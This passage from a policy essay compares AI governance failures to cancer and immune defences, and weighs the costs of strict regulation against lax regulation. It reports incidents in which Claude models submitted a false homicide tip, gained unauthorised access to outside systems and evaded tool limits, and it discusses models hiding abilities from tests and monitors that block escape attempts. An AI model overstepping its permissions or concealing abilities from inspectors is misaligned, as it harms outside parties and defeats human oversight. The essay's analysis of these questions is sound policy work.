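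Rotation limits how long an enforcer has to grow friendly with a company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, rotates the examiners in charge of large banks after about five years. AI evaluators' stays are currently too short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a stay of four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* one of six weeks, so staff may leave soon after learning how the company's systems work. A term of two or three years would be a better compromise. Rotation does little to stop evaluators from favoring a company they hope to join. A cooling-off period before they can work there is more useful, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such periods in its rules.

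Outside funding deals with a different pressure, an evaluator's financial dependence on the company it evaluates. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company thinks pooled or government money would be better. Pooled money works only if contributors cannot withdraw it after a bad report. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. As long as that money does not come from developers, METR could keep operating after a dispute with any of them, but it could not evaluate a company that denied it access, and only a law could guarantee that access.

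Published findings let voters, journalists and rival evaluators check an enforcer's work, but they are less useful when the important evidence is secret. A law could require companies to give the full version to a second body, such as a court or a legislative committee, which would confirm that each redaction was justified. Publicity is not always enough. In the bribery experiment, making leaders' conduct visible raised contributions in some conditions but lowered them further where leaders were weak and cooperation brought little benefit.

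Courts can restrain both captured and overbearing regulators, and judges with secure jobs depend on neither the company nor the agency. Since 2024, US courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. This makes it easier to stop a regulator that exceeds its powers, but it can also help companies escape rules the public needs. Courts also cannot act until someone with the right to sue brings a case, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than a developer needs to train its next model.

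## Cancer and what a breakdown of AI governance would look like

Even honest enforcers sometimes miss a cheat, and in an animal's body the result can be cancer. Selection among cells, which a healthy body suppresses, resumes in a tumour and favours whichever cells multiply fastest, even if they kill the animal.

Colon cancer usually develops over decades. The first mutation often disables *APC*, a gene that limits cell division, and the mutant cell's descendants form a small growth called a polyp. Most polyps never become dangerous. But in a polyp of a million cells, the next mutation can occur in any one of them. A mutation that speeds up division further, often in the gene *KRAS*, produces a faster-growing group inside the polyp. Later mutations, often in the gene *TP53*, allow damaged cells to survive when they would normally self-destruct.

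A tumour more than a millimetre or two across cannot get enough oxygen from nearby blood vessels, so selection favours cells that release signals that make new vessels grow. It also favours cells that the immune system fails to recognise. As the tumour uses up its surroundings, cells that can move away do better than cells that stay. Some reach other organs through the blood, and this spread causes most deaths from cancer.

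### Five kinds of cooperation

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe five kinds of cooperation that a complex body needs and that cancer cells break:

| Cooperation | Healthy cells | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled division | Divide when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Kill themselves when damaged or surplus | Survive |
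| Fair use of resources | Share the blood supply | Draw in new vessels and take more than their share |
| Division of labour | Do a specialised job | Lose their specialised form and stop working |
| Care of the shared environment | Maintain the material around them | Break it down and invade |

One survey looked for cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. It found cells that had stopped doing their specialised jobs in every group with such growths. Evidence that cells took extra resources or damaged their surroundings came only from animals and plants, perhaps because biologists have studied the other groups less.

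Every case in the review combined uncontrolled growth in cell numbers with at least one other failure: cells didn't do their work, share resources or maintain their surroundings. The review suggests that cancer may require both. By the same reasoning, rapid growth alone is weak evidence that an AI developer is cheating, since a company may also grow fast because its product is good.

Cancer cells may even start to cooperate. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis suggests that selection among clusters of cancer cells could favour those whose members make growth signals for the whole cluster. Companies that break a rule could likewise help one another hide the violation.

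### Why elephants do not get more cancer

Elephants and whales don't get cancer in proportion to their number of cells. Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as people and whales about 1,000 times as many, so they would get cancer about 100 and 1,000 times as often if every cell carried the same risk. Biologists call this mismatch Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that cancer kills about 5% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people.

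Later studies disagree about whether cancer risk rises with body size. In 2022 Orsolya Vincze and colleagues found no link between body size and deaths from cancer among zoo mammals. In 2025 George Butler and colleagues found that larger species did get somewhat more cancer, but far from 100 times more.

A simplified calculation shows how a large animal could manage this. Suppose an animal has 10 trillion cells, and each of its safeguards against cancer fails independently in one cell in 1,000. With five safeguards, all of them would fail in an average of 0.01 cells per animal, or one cell in every 100 animals. An animal 100 times larger with the same five safeguards would average one such cell. A sixth safeguard would reduce that to 0.001, a tenth of the smaller animal's average. So a large increase in size may require only a small increase in protection. Real safeguards are less independent,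 because a mutant cell that gets past one multiplies and gives the next safeguard more chances to fail.

Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while people have one from each parent. The gene's protein, p53, can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it kill itself. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists are still working out how many of them function. But Ågren, Davies and Foster report that elephant cells kill themselves much more readily than human cells when their DNA is damaged. (Too much of this protection can make an animal age early.)

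Mole rats rely on other safeguards. Naked mole rat cells stop dividing when only slightly crowded. In blind mole rats, overgrowing cells release a signal that kills them and their neighbours. When Aktipis and colleagues wrote their review, more than 380 post-mortems of naked mole rats had revealed no malignant tumours, though veterinarians have since found a few.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

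The cells of an ordinary cancer, like other mutant body cells, die with their host, so Howe and colleagues call them short-sighted cheats. Conditions inside a tumour also keep changing, which makes it harder for selection to improve the cells. Cancer therefore tends to appear where the body's defences happen to be weakest.

A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading from one animal to another. A tumour that dogs pass on mainly during mating began in a single dog thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread facial tumours by biting each other, and the disease has killed most of the devils in many areas since biologists first saw it in 1996. Cancer cells from clams and other shellfish can travel through seawater and sometimes infect a different species. Aktipis and colleagues cite surveys in which up to 95% of the softshell clams in some populations had blood cancer.

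Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, counts these cancers as evolving populations in their own right. Unlike ordinary tumours, they have had time to adapt to their hosts' defences.

Ågren, Davies and Foster attribute the spread of the devils' tumour to a lack of variety in the genes that help devils reject foreign tissue. A tumour that gets past one devil's defences can therefore get past many others. Hannah Siddle and colleagues found in 2013 that the tumour cells also don't display the surface molecules that would identify them as foreign. The devils now seem to be evolving resistance.

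AI inspection could have the same weakness. If every country used the same safety test, a developer that learned to beat it in one country could beat it everywhere.

### Signs of a breakdown in AI governance

The table compares possible failures of AI governance with what happens in cancer. "Hypothetical" means that no case among AI developers is publicly known.

| Failure | Counterpart in cancer | Status in late 2026 | Warning sign |
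|---|---|---|---|
| A developer hides a model's abilities from inspectors | Evading the immune system | Hypothetical | The model does better in use than in official tests |
| A developer moves to a country with weaker rules | Spreading to another organ | Partly observed | Training moves abroad as a rule takes effect |
| A careless developer draws capital and chips away from careful rivals | Capturing the blood supply | Partly observed | Investment rises as safety work falls |
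| A developer ignores an order to withdraw a model | Escaping programmed death | Partly observed | The model stays available after the deadline |
| An auditor overlooks problems to keep a client | Abandoning a specialised job | Hypothetical | Audits never find anything serious |
| A developer's AI systems interfere with other people's | Damaging the shared environment | Observed | Outsiders report unexplained activity |
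| Stolen or leaked weights spread after their source has closed | Transmissible cancer | Partly observed | Copies and modified versions appear online |

The lack of known cases of hidden abilities in AI models is weak evidence that none exist, because abilities that are successfully hidden don't get reported. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI inspector could similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour when customers use it.

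Some developers have already moved training across borders to get around a rule. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips, which US rules kept them from buying in China. This case only partly matches a breakdown of AI governance, because the US rules were meant to hold back a rival country rather than to make AI safer.

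The evidence on whether investors favour careless AI companies is mixed. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual safety report. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the omission, but xAI raised $20 billion the following January. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, raised even more a month later. Investors evidently do not punish carelessness much, but these cases don't show that they prefer it.

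In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. Two years earlier, OpenAI had changed its product to satisfy the same authority. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data only after DeepSeek's response, so the case shows a company denying a regulator's power rather than defying an order to withdraw a dangerous model.

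Leaked weights are the closest match to a transmissible cancer. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not recover them all, and shutting down the company would not have deleted them. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, but a similar leak of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be much worse, and punishing the developer would come too late.

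### How long detection takes

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had interfered with real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

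One case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. They then found the tip in the website's records, listed as spam.

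The police therefore heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, though Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating. Another incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of records that the search had missed. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering records for the evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

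In these incidents, AI models did things their developer had not intended. They do not show a company defying its regulator. Anthropic looked for the problems, told those affected and published the results, and a company trying to hide its conduct would do none of these. A regulator should therefore expect to take longer to learn of deliberate cheating.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the White House now requires disclosure, but a company can disclose only what it has noticed. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines have the same gap, because they start when the developer learns of an incident. Slow detection also weakens a waiting period between models. If detection takes 81 days, a developer would not discover a problem from the first day until near the end of the 90-day wait that Amodei recommends, and long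 after the end of the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted.

Automatic monitoring can be much faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The system blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It can stop only behaviour it recognises, so the slower searches are still necessary.

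### Why several defences are better than one

The body has several defences against cancer. A damaged cell may stop dividing or kill itself. Mutant blood stem cells often turn into a cell type that no longer divides, and tissues can push out clumps of cancerous cells. The immune system destroys some of those that remain. The lining of the gut is divided into millions of tiny pits, each with a few stem cells of its own, which makes it harder for a mutant cell to spread beyond its pit.

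If three defences each miss 10% of cheats and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of cheats will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A single defence that missed 1% would let through ten times as many. Several ordinary defences may also be easier to build than one that almost never fails.

As with evaluators who share a data source, the advantage disappears if one cause can disable all the defences. Let *s* be the chance of such a shared failure. If each of *n* defences still misses 10% of cheats overall, the chance that all of them fail is

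*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⁿ, where *q* = (0.1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

| Chance of a shared failure | Three defences all fail | Five defences all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Once the chance of a shared failure reaches 1%, three defences are no better than the single strong one, and adding two more hardly helps. Defences against cancer can also fail together. The protein p53 helps control both cell division and cell death, so losing it weakens two defences at once. People who inherit one faulty copy of *TP53*, the gene for p53, have a very high risk of cancer.

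Anthropic's four break-ins also had a common cause. They all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had connected those tests to the internet. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, so they had less reason to be careful. As is normal in such tests, they also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products. The false assumption that the tests were offline had therefore weakened several defences.

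The Philadelphia website's handling of spam was a more independent defence because it did not depend on Anthropic's staff, software or assumptions. After the company failed to prevent the false tip, the website kept it from reaching detectives. But it also left the police unaware that anything had gone wrong, so a defence that alerts no one should keep records that someone reviews.

For AI developers, independent defences might include an outside evaluator, protected whistleblowers, a registry of chips and a regulator that can test models itself, as long as the developer has not captured the people running them.

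### Where the comparison with cancer misleads

A tumour cannot plan how to evade the immune system, so a mutation that hides its cells has to occur by chance before selection can favour it. An AI developer can read the inspection rules in advance, prepare for the tests and lobby to change them. But unlike a tumour, a developer can also respond to threats and rewards, so a regulator may be able to deter cheating before it begins.

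A tumour that kills its host usually dies with it, whereas a company that breaks the rules may expect to win. Its managers might believe that skipping safeguards offers a 90% chance of a lasting lead and a 10% chance of disaster. If they also believe that a rival will take the same gamble, they may think that holding back would give up the lead without making anyone safer. A company that won could use its wealth and influence to rewrite the rules it had broken.

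Cancer and cheating by an AI developer also call for different responses. Surgeons try to remove every cancer cell because cancer cells seldom return to normal. A developer caught cheating can replace its managers, repair its safeguards and keep serving its customers, so a regulator should not assume that the company has to be shut down.

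## The costs of suppression: lost adaptability and overreach

The defences that keep cancer rare have drawbacks even when they work. A body that stops its cells competing loses any useful traits that competition might have produced, and a defence sensitive enough to catch most cheating cells will sometimes attack healthy ones. An AI regulator could likewise block useful experiments or stop safe models.

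### What Volvox gave up

The alga *Volvox carteri* is unusually thorough at preventing conflict among its cells. It is a swimming sphere with 2,000 to 4,000 body cells and up to 16 reproductive cells. The body cells stop dividing in the embryo and never start again, because a gene called *regA* keeps them too small to divide. They die at about five days old.

Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*, argue that stopping body cells from dividing limited the evolvability of the alga *Volvox*, its capacity to produce useful new forms. Because these cells cannot divide, an adult *Volvox* cannot grow, repair itself or outlive its original cells, and it has no stock of cells from which new tissues could evolve. It has only two types of cell, whereas the worm *C. elegans* has more than 20 types among just 959 body cells.

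The block on division does protect the colony. Mutations that disable *regA* are fairly common, and they turn body cells into reproductive cells, which cannot swim, so the colony drifts away from the light. In the laboratory, where swimming hardly matters, these mutants do better than normal *Volvox*, but biologists have not found established populations of them in nature.

*Volvox* is weak evidence that suppression limits evolution in general. Its relatives *Gonium* and *Eudorina* have no sterile cells, yet they have stayed simple too, so something else may have held back the whole group. One possible cause is their rigid cell wall, which prevents a cell from swimming through more than about five rounds of division. Still, most animals control their body cells without stopping all division, which lets them grow and heal but also allows cancer. A permanent ban on training large AI models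 would be closer to what *Volvox* does, since it would end useful work along with the dangerous kind.

### What plants keep

Plant cells have more freedom. Because the stem cells that build a shoot also form its flowers, a mutation in the shoot can reach the seeds. Growers have propagated such mutations by grafting buds from altered branches. Cruzan, Streisfeld and Schwoch (2022), in *Fitness effects of somatic mutations accumulating during vegetative growth*, note that many varieties of citrus, apples and wine grapes arose this way.

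A shoot tip holds a limited number of stem cells, so faster-dividing cells displace slower ones. This competition can remove harmful mutations before any seed forms and occasionally spread a useful one. To test whether mutations in the surviving cells affect offspring, Cruzan and his co-authors pollinated monkeyflowers either within one flower or between two stems of the same plant. Both crosses are self-fertilisation, but only the first can give offspring two copies of a mutation that arose in a single stem. Several groups of offspring from the within-flower crosses did better than those from the between-stem crosses.

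In *Inheritance of somatic mutations can affect fitness in monkeyflowers*, Streisfeld, Crown and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a shrub that already copes well with drought. They stopped watering 960 seedlings and scored their health every other day until all had died. Most groups showed no effect from the mutations, but some tolerated drought significantly better.

The importance of these mutations in nature is uncertain. Beaulieu, Avila de Dios and Seymour (2026), in *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis*, found more than 12,000 of them in a 149-year-old orange tree in California, and signs that selection among cells had influenced which mutations lasted. Several earlier plant studies found little or no such selection, perhaps because they detected far fewer mutations. Plants also seem to accumulate mutations at about the same rate per generation as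 animals. Some biologists take this as a sign that plants set aside future reproductive cells earlier than they appear to.

Amundson, Marimuthu and colleagues (2025) report in *Spatial variation in the mutation rate within the plant shoot apical meristem* that the outer layer of a plant's shoot tip mutates faster than the layer beneath it, which produces the eggs and sperm. They propose that this difference balances accuracy against adaptability. AI developers could strike a similar balance by trying new methods on small models first and adopting only the successful ones in frontier models.

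### When a defence attacks the body

The immune system has to recognise infections it has never encountered, so the body makes white blood cells called T cells with a huge variety of receptors. Some T cells have receptors that fit the body's own molecules. The thymus, an organ in the chest, kills many of these cells before they reach the blood, and other cells restrain those that get through. If these safeguards fail, T cells may destroy the cells that make insulin, which causes type 1 diabetes, or the insulation around nerves, as in multiple sclerosis. In a 2023 study of the medical records of 22 million people in the UK, Nathalie Conrad and colleagues found that about one in ten had an autoimmune disease.

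Cancer drugs called checkpoint inhibitors show the trade-off between suppressing tumours and sparing healthy tissue. Tumours can survive by activating signals that restrain T cells, and these drugs block those signals. In a 2015 trial led by James Larkin, tumours shrank in 44% of melanoma patients who took one such drug and in 58% of those who took two. Severe side effects occurred in 16% of patients on one drug and 55% of those on two, often because T cells had attacked healthy organs. Autoimmune disease can have other causes, such as a faulty gene or an infection that resembles the body's own tissue, but a more aggressive immune response raises the risk.

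The protein p53, which stops damaged cells from dividing or kills them, can do harm by acting too often. *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* (Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2002) describes mice, produced by accident, with a shortened copy of the p53 gene that seemed to make the normal copy more active.

| | Normal mice | Mice with overactive p53 |
|---|---|---|
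| Number of mice | 56 | 35 |
| Mice with tumours | Over 45% | Under 6% |
| Median lifespan | 118 weeks | 96 weeks |
| Maximum lifespan | 164 weeks | 136 weeks |

The mutant mice had far less cancer than normal mice, but their median lifespan was almost a fifth shorter. By 18 months nearly all had lost weight and developed hunched backs. Later their bones thinned, their organs shrank and their wounds healed slowly. A likely reason is that p53 had exhausted the stem cells that replace worn-out tissue.

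The mutation had also deleted at least one neighbouring gene, so p53 may not explain all of its effects. In *Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow* (Guest, Ilic and colleagues, 2015), mice bred with the same mutation died just as early but grew fat instead of thin and did not develop hunched backs. The researchers suspected that a difference in the mice's other genes was the cause. But *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* (Carrasco-Garcia, Moreno and colleagues, 2017) reports that a separate strain with constantly active p53 also resisted tumours and aged early.

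Researchers later avoided this problem by giving mice an extra copy of the intact p53 gene with its usual controls. *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* explains that the extra copy provided more protection only when cells needed it. These mice resisted cancer and had normal lifespans. *Peto's Paradox* compares them to elephants, which also have extra copies of the gene. Mice that also had an extra copy of *Arf*, a gene that helps activate p53, had a median lifespan 16% longer than normal, according to Lab Online's *Arf, Arf for super-p53*. They still lived longer when researchers excluded the mice that died of cancer.

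So the harm came from p53 that was always active, and mice could safely have more of it if damage switched it on. The response also varies with the damage. Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues note that p53 sometimes only pauses a cell so the cell can repair its DNA.

### How strict a test should be

False alarms are a particular problem when the danger is rare. Suppose AI developers plan 1,000 training runs, and ten would produce a dangerous model. A test catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If the developers stop every flagged run, they stop nine dangerous runs and about 50 safe ones, so about five out of six stopped runs are safe.

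The test may still be worth using. If a wrongly stopped run costs $10 million and a dangerous one does $1 billion of harm, the false alarms cost about $500 million and the test prevents $9 billion of harm. A regulator could also make the test more lenient or stricter. The table compares a lenient version, assumed to catch 70% of dangerous runs and flag 1% of safe ones, with a strict version, assumed to catch 99% and flag 30%. It shows the total cost of both kinds of error, in billions of dollars, for different amounts of harm per dangerous run.

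| Policy | $0.1bn harm per run | $1bn | $10bn | $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Lenient test | **0.4** | 3.1 | 30.1 | 300.1 |
| Original test | 0.6 | **1.5** | 10.5 | 100.5 |
| Strict test | 3.0 | 3.1 | **4.0** | 13.0 |
| Stop every run | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | **9.9** |

Each column has a different best policy, in bold. In general, a regulator that wants the lowest expected cost should stop a run if its probability of being dangerous is greater than

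*F* / (*F* + *H*)

where *F* is the cost of stopping a safe run and *H* is the harm from allowing a dangerous one. If *F* is $10 million and *H* is $1 billion, the threshold is just under 1%. If *H* is only $100 million, it is about 9%.

Two people can therefore agree on how well a test works and still disagree about whether to use it, because they expect different amounts of harm. The last row of the table also understates the loss from stopping every training run. Stopping one run in a thousand delays some products, but stopping all of them would end frontier development, a loss much more than 990 times as large.

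### What regulation has cost in other industries

American nuclear plants became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s while safety rules multiplied, but the rules account for only part of the increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Indirect costs can't be fully separated from the effects of regulation, because a rule that changes halfway through construction can also increase the bill for engineers and supervisors.

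South Korea's reactor construction costs fell as its builders repeated similar designs, according to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. Critics replied that the figures came from the industry and were unaudited. In 2012 it emerged that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the apparent efficiency may have come from weak checks.

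Too much caution about nuclear power can also kill people. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity.

In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. In the classic estimate of the law's effect, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year to 16. Critics pointed out that the decline had started before the law and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, where the rules changed less. The productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but about twice as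 much in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline.

A later reform allows a more direct comparison of the two errors. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Deadlines may therefore make the test more lenient as well as reducing delay, whereas hiring reviewers only reduces delay.

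Officials have their own reason to be too strict. Victims and newspapers can identify a harmful drug that officials approved, but patients who die while officials delay a good one seldom know that it would have saved them.

### What AI could lose

A strict regime could reduce the number of approaches to AI safety. If a law in 2020 had allowed only existing developers to train large models, the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic could not have trained theirs. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In 2024 OpenAI described a way of training its models to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI might have developed its method even if Anthropic had never existed, and Anthropic's arrival also added a competitor to the race. But a regulator that licensed only a few developers would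 have fewer ideas to choose from, and one that prescribed a single safety method would give developers little reason to look for a better one.

Phone apps offer some evidence of how strongly rules can deter newcomers. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably invaded people's privacy, which the law was meant to stop, but others would have become useful products. Frontier AI has very few developers, so losing even one potential entrant could matter.

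Delaying a model may lose large benefits. Suppose a model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a 90-day delay pushed back every later step by the same amount, about 2,500 more people would die. The loss would be much smaller if clinical trials or factories were the bottleneck, or if an older model could do the same work.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Supporters of strict rules could reply that a developer can usually release a wrongly delayed model later, but nobody can recall stolen weights or an engineered disease. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this irreversibility justifies extra caution when waiting will bring better information.

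Imagine a model that has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case it brings $2 billion of benefits, and a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Releasing it now is worth $0.9 billion on average. Waiting six months would reduce the benefits to $1.8 billion. If testing revealed for certain whether the model was safe, waiting would be worth $1.71 billion. If the developer learned nothing, it would be worth only $0.71 billion. A pause is therefore most valuable when someone uses it to learn whether the model is safe.

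The reply is strongest for a catastrophe that would kill a large part of humanity, because no later benefit could make up for it. It cannot justify every restriction, because almost any new technology has some tiny chance of disaster. A regulator also needs evidence that the danger is plausible and that the rule would reduce it. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients can die waiting for treatment and a careful developer that stops may permanently lose its lead to a careless one.

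### Europe's postponement

The EU loosened its AI Act before anyone could measure most of its effects. The Act requires developers of AI for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

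The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was a good reason for some delay, since companies cannot easily comply with a duty that nobody has explained in detail. In 2025, more than 40 European business leaders had asked for a two-year pause. Civil rights groups objected that people wrongly rejected by an algorithm for a job or a loan would wait longer for protection.

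The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared early had already spent money that slower rivals saved. If companies now expect another postponement, they have less reason to prepare for 2027. But the amendment also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, because the harm is clear and banning them sacrifices little benefit.

### Rules that cost less

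A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision, usually on a limited scale and with some protection from penalties. Under the AI Act, a company in a sandbox that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines, but it must still pay for any harm it causes. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital afterwards. This suggests that sandboxes help newcomers, though it isn't evidence about safety. A sandbox suits an AI tool for sorting loan applications, because the regulator can limit the number of customers. It is much less suitable for a model that might escape, as Anthropic learned when a configuration error connected supposedly offline tests to the internet.

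An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but they may do so badly. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire. In July 2023 it failed to renew a programme to protect hazardous chemical plants from terrorists, and federal inspectors lost their authority to check the plants. For AI, it would be safer to put expiry dates on technical details, such as computing thresholds and required tests, and to make the regulator's basic powers permanent. An outdated test would then expire without leaving the industry unsupervised.

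Graduated triggers most resemble normally regulated p53, because the restrictions grow with the evidence of danger. A regulator could screen every training run cheaply, examine the suspicious ones more closely and stop only those that failed again. Suppose it gave every run the strict test from the table, then gave the original test to those the strict one flagged. If the tests' errors were independent, the regulator would miss 1.1 dangerous runs and stop about 15 safe ones. If each missed dangerous run did $1 billion of harm, the errors would cost $1.24 billion, less than with any single test in the table.

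About 307 runs would need the second test. Adding it would save money overall if it cost less than roughly $800,000 per run, including the cost of delay. But if the same trick worked on both tests, the second would clear dangerous runs that the first had flagged.

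## Where AI developers differ from cells, genes and insects

Natural selection refined the p53 response over hundreds of millions of years by acting on animals in which it worked better or worse. AI regulators have no such history, and AI companies differ from cells in several other ways. Each difference undermines some of the lessons from biology but not others.

### More and less Darwinian populations

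Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in success) are only a minimum. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and proposes several measures of it, which Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss in their reviews of the book. The table uses four of these measures, and its entries for developers are rough judgements.

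| Measure | Free-living microbes | Cells in a healthy body | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance of offspring to parents | Very close | Very close | Few clear offspring |
| Variation among members | High | Low | Moderate |
| Success at the expense of other members | Common | Rare | Common |
| Success due to a member's own traits | Mostly | Hardly, because position decides which cells become eggs | Partly, alongside funding and luck |

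Godfrey-Smith calls a population's movement away from the clearest cases of Darwinian populations "de-Darwinizing". Mechanisms that suppress competition, such as policing and fair meiosis, have this effect. A regulator would be trying to have a similar effect on companies, which are already less Darwinian than microbes.

### Few companies and hardly any offspring

When a population is small, luck can easily outweigh selection. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of going out of business in a given year and a careless one has a 5% chance. With 1,000 of each, the careful group would almost certainly have more failures. With two of each, there is a 17% chance that the careful group has more failures, an 8% chance that the careless group does, and a 75% chance of a tie. So when there are only a few developers, careful ones may survive even if competition favors careless ones.

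Small numbers make policing easier, however, because in Frank's model each member of a small group bears more of the damage from competition.

Developers also rarely reproduce. On Godfrey-Smith's account, parents reproduce when they are mainly responsible for creating a new individual of their own kind. The founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI staff comes fairly close. But most of Anthropic's money came from elsewhere, and its founders wanted it to differ from OpenAI. Godfrey-Smith raises a similar doubt about whether a buffalo herd that grows and then splits has reproduced, or only the buffalo have.

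AI companies can spread by growing rather than by leaving offspring, which weakens every lesson that depends on descent, including those about single-cell bottlenecks, heritability and the germline. A training licence may still be a good idea, but the evidence for it has to come mostly from how licences work in other industries. The lesson that competition can harm the group still holds, because a careless company can do as much damage by growing as it could by reproducing.

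### Companies that copy one another

A company can adopt a rival's methods within months, whereas a liver cell cannot adopt a useful mutation from a neighbour. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that living things have one-way lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that companies often combine ideas from many competitors' products, especially when some publish their work openly. Employees also carry ideas between companies, and California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

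Copying could make developers behave more like relatives. In Frank's model, relatedness (*r*) measures how far the group's average follows one member's behaviour. Suppose there are five developers, and each of the other four copies a share *m* of any change that one of them makes. Then *r* is (1 + 4*m*)/5, and the model gives these results without policing:

| Share of a change that rivals copy | Relatedness (*r*) | Competitiveness | Fitness of each developer |
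|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A developer that expects its rivals to copy it gains little by racing, because they will soon race too. But the table is based on the doubtful assumption that rivals copy restraint as readily as haste. If they copied half of any increase in competitiveness and none of any decrease, every level from 0.4 to 0.8 would be stable, so an industry that was already racing would go on racing. A regulator that brought competitiveness down to 0.4 might then be able to relax its controls, since no developer would gain by speeding up again. This would work only if each developer expected its rivals to respond before it had won a lasting lead.

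### Planning, leaving and changing the rules

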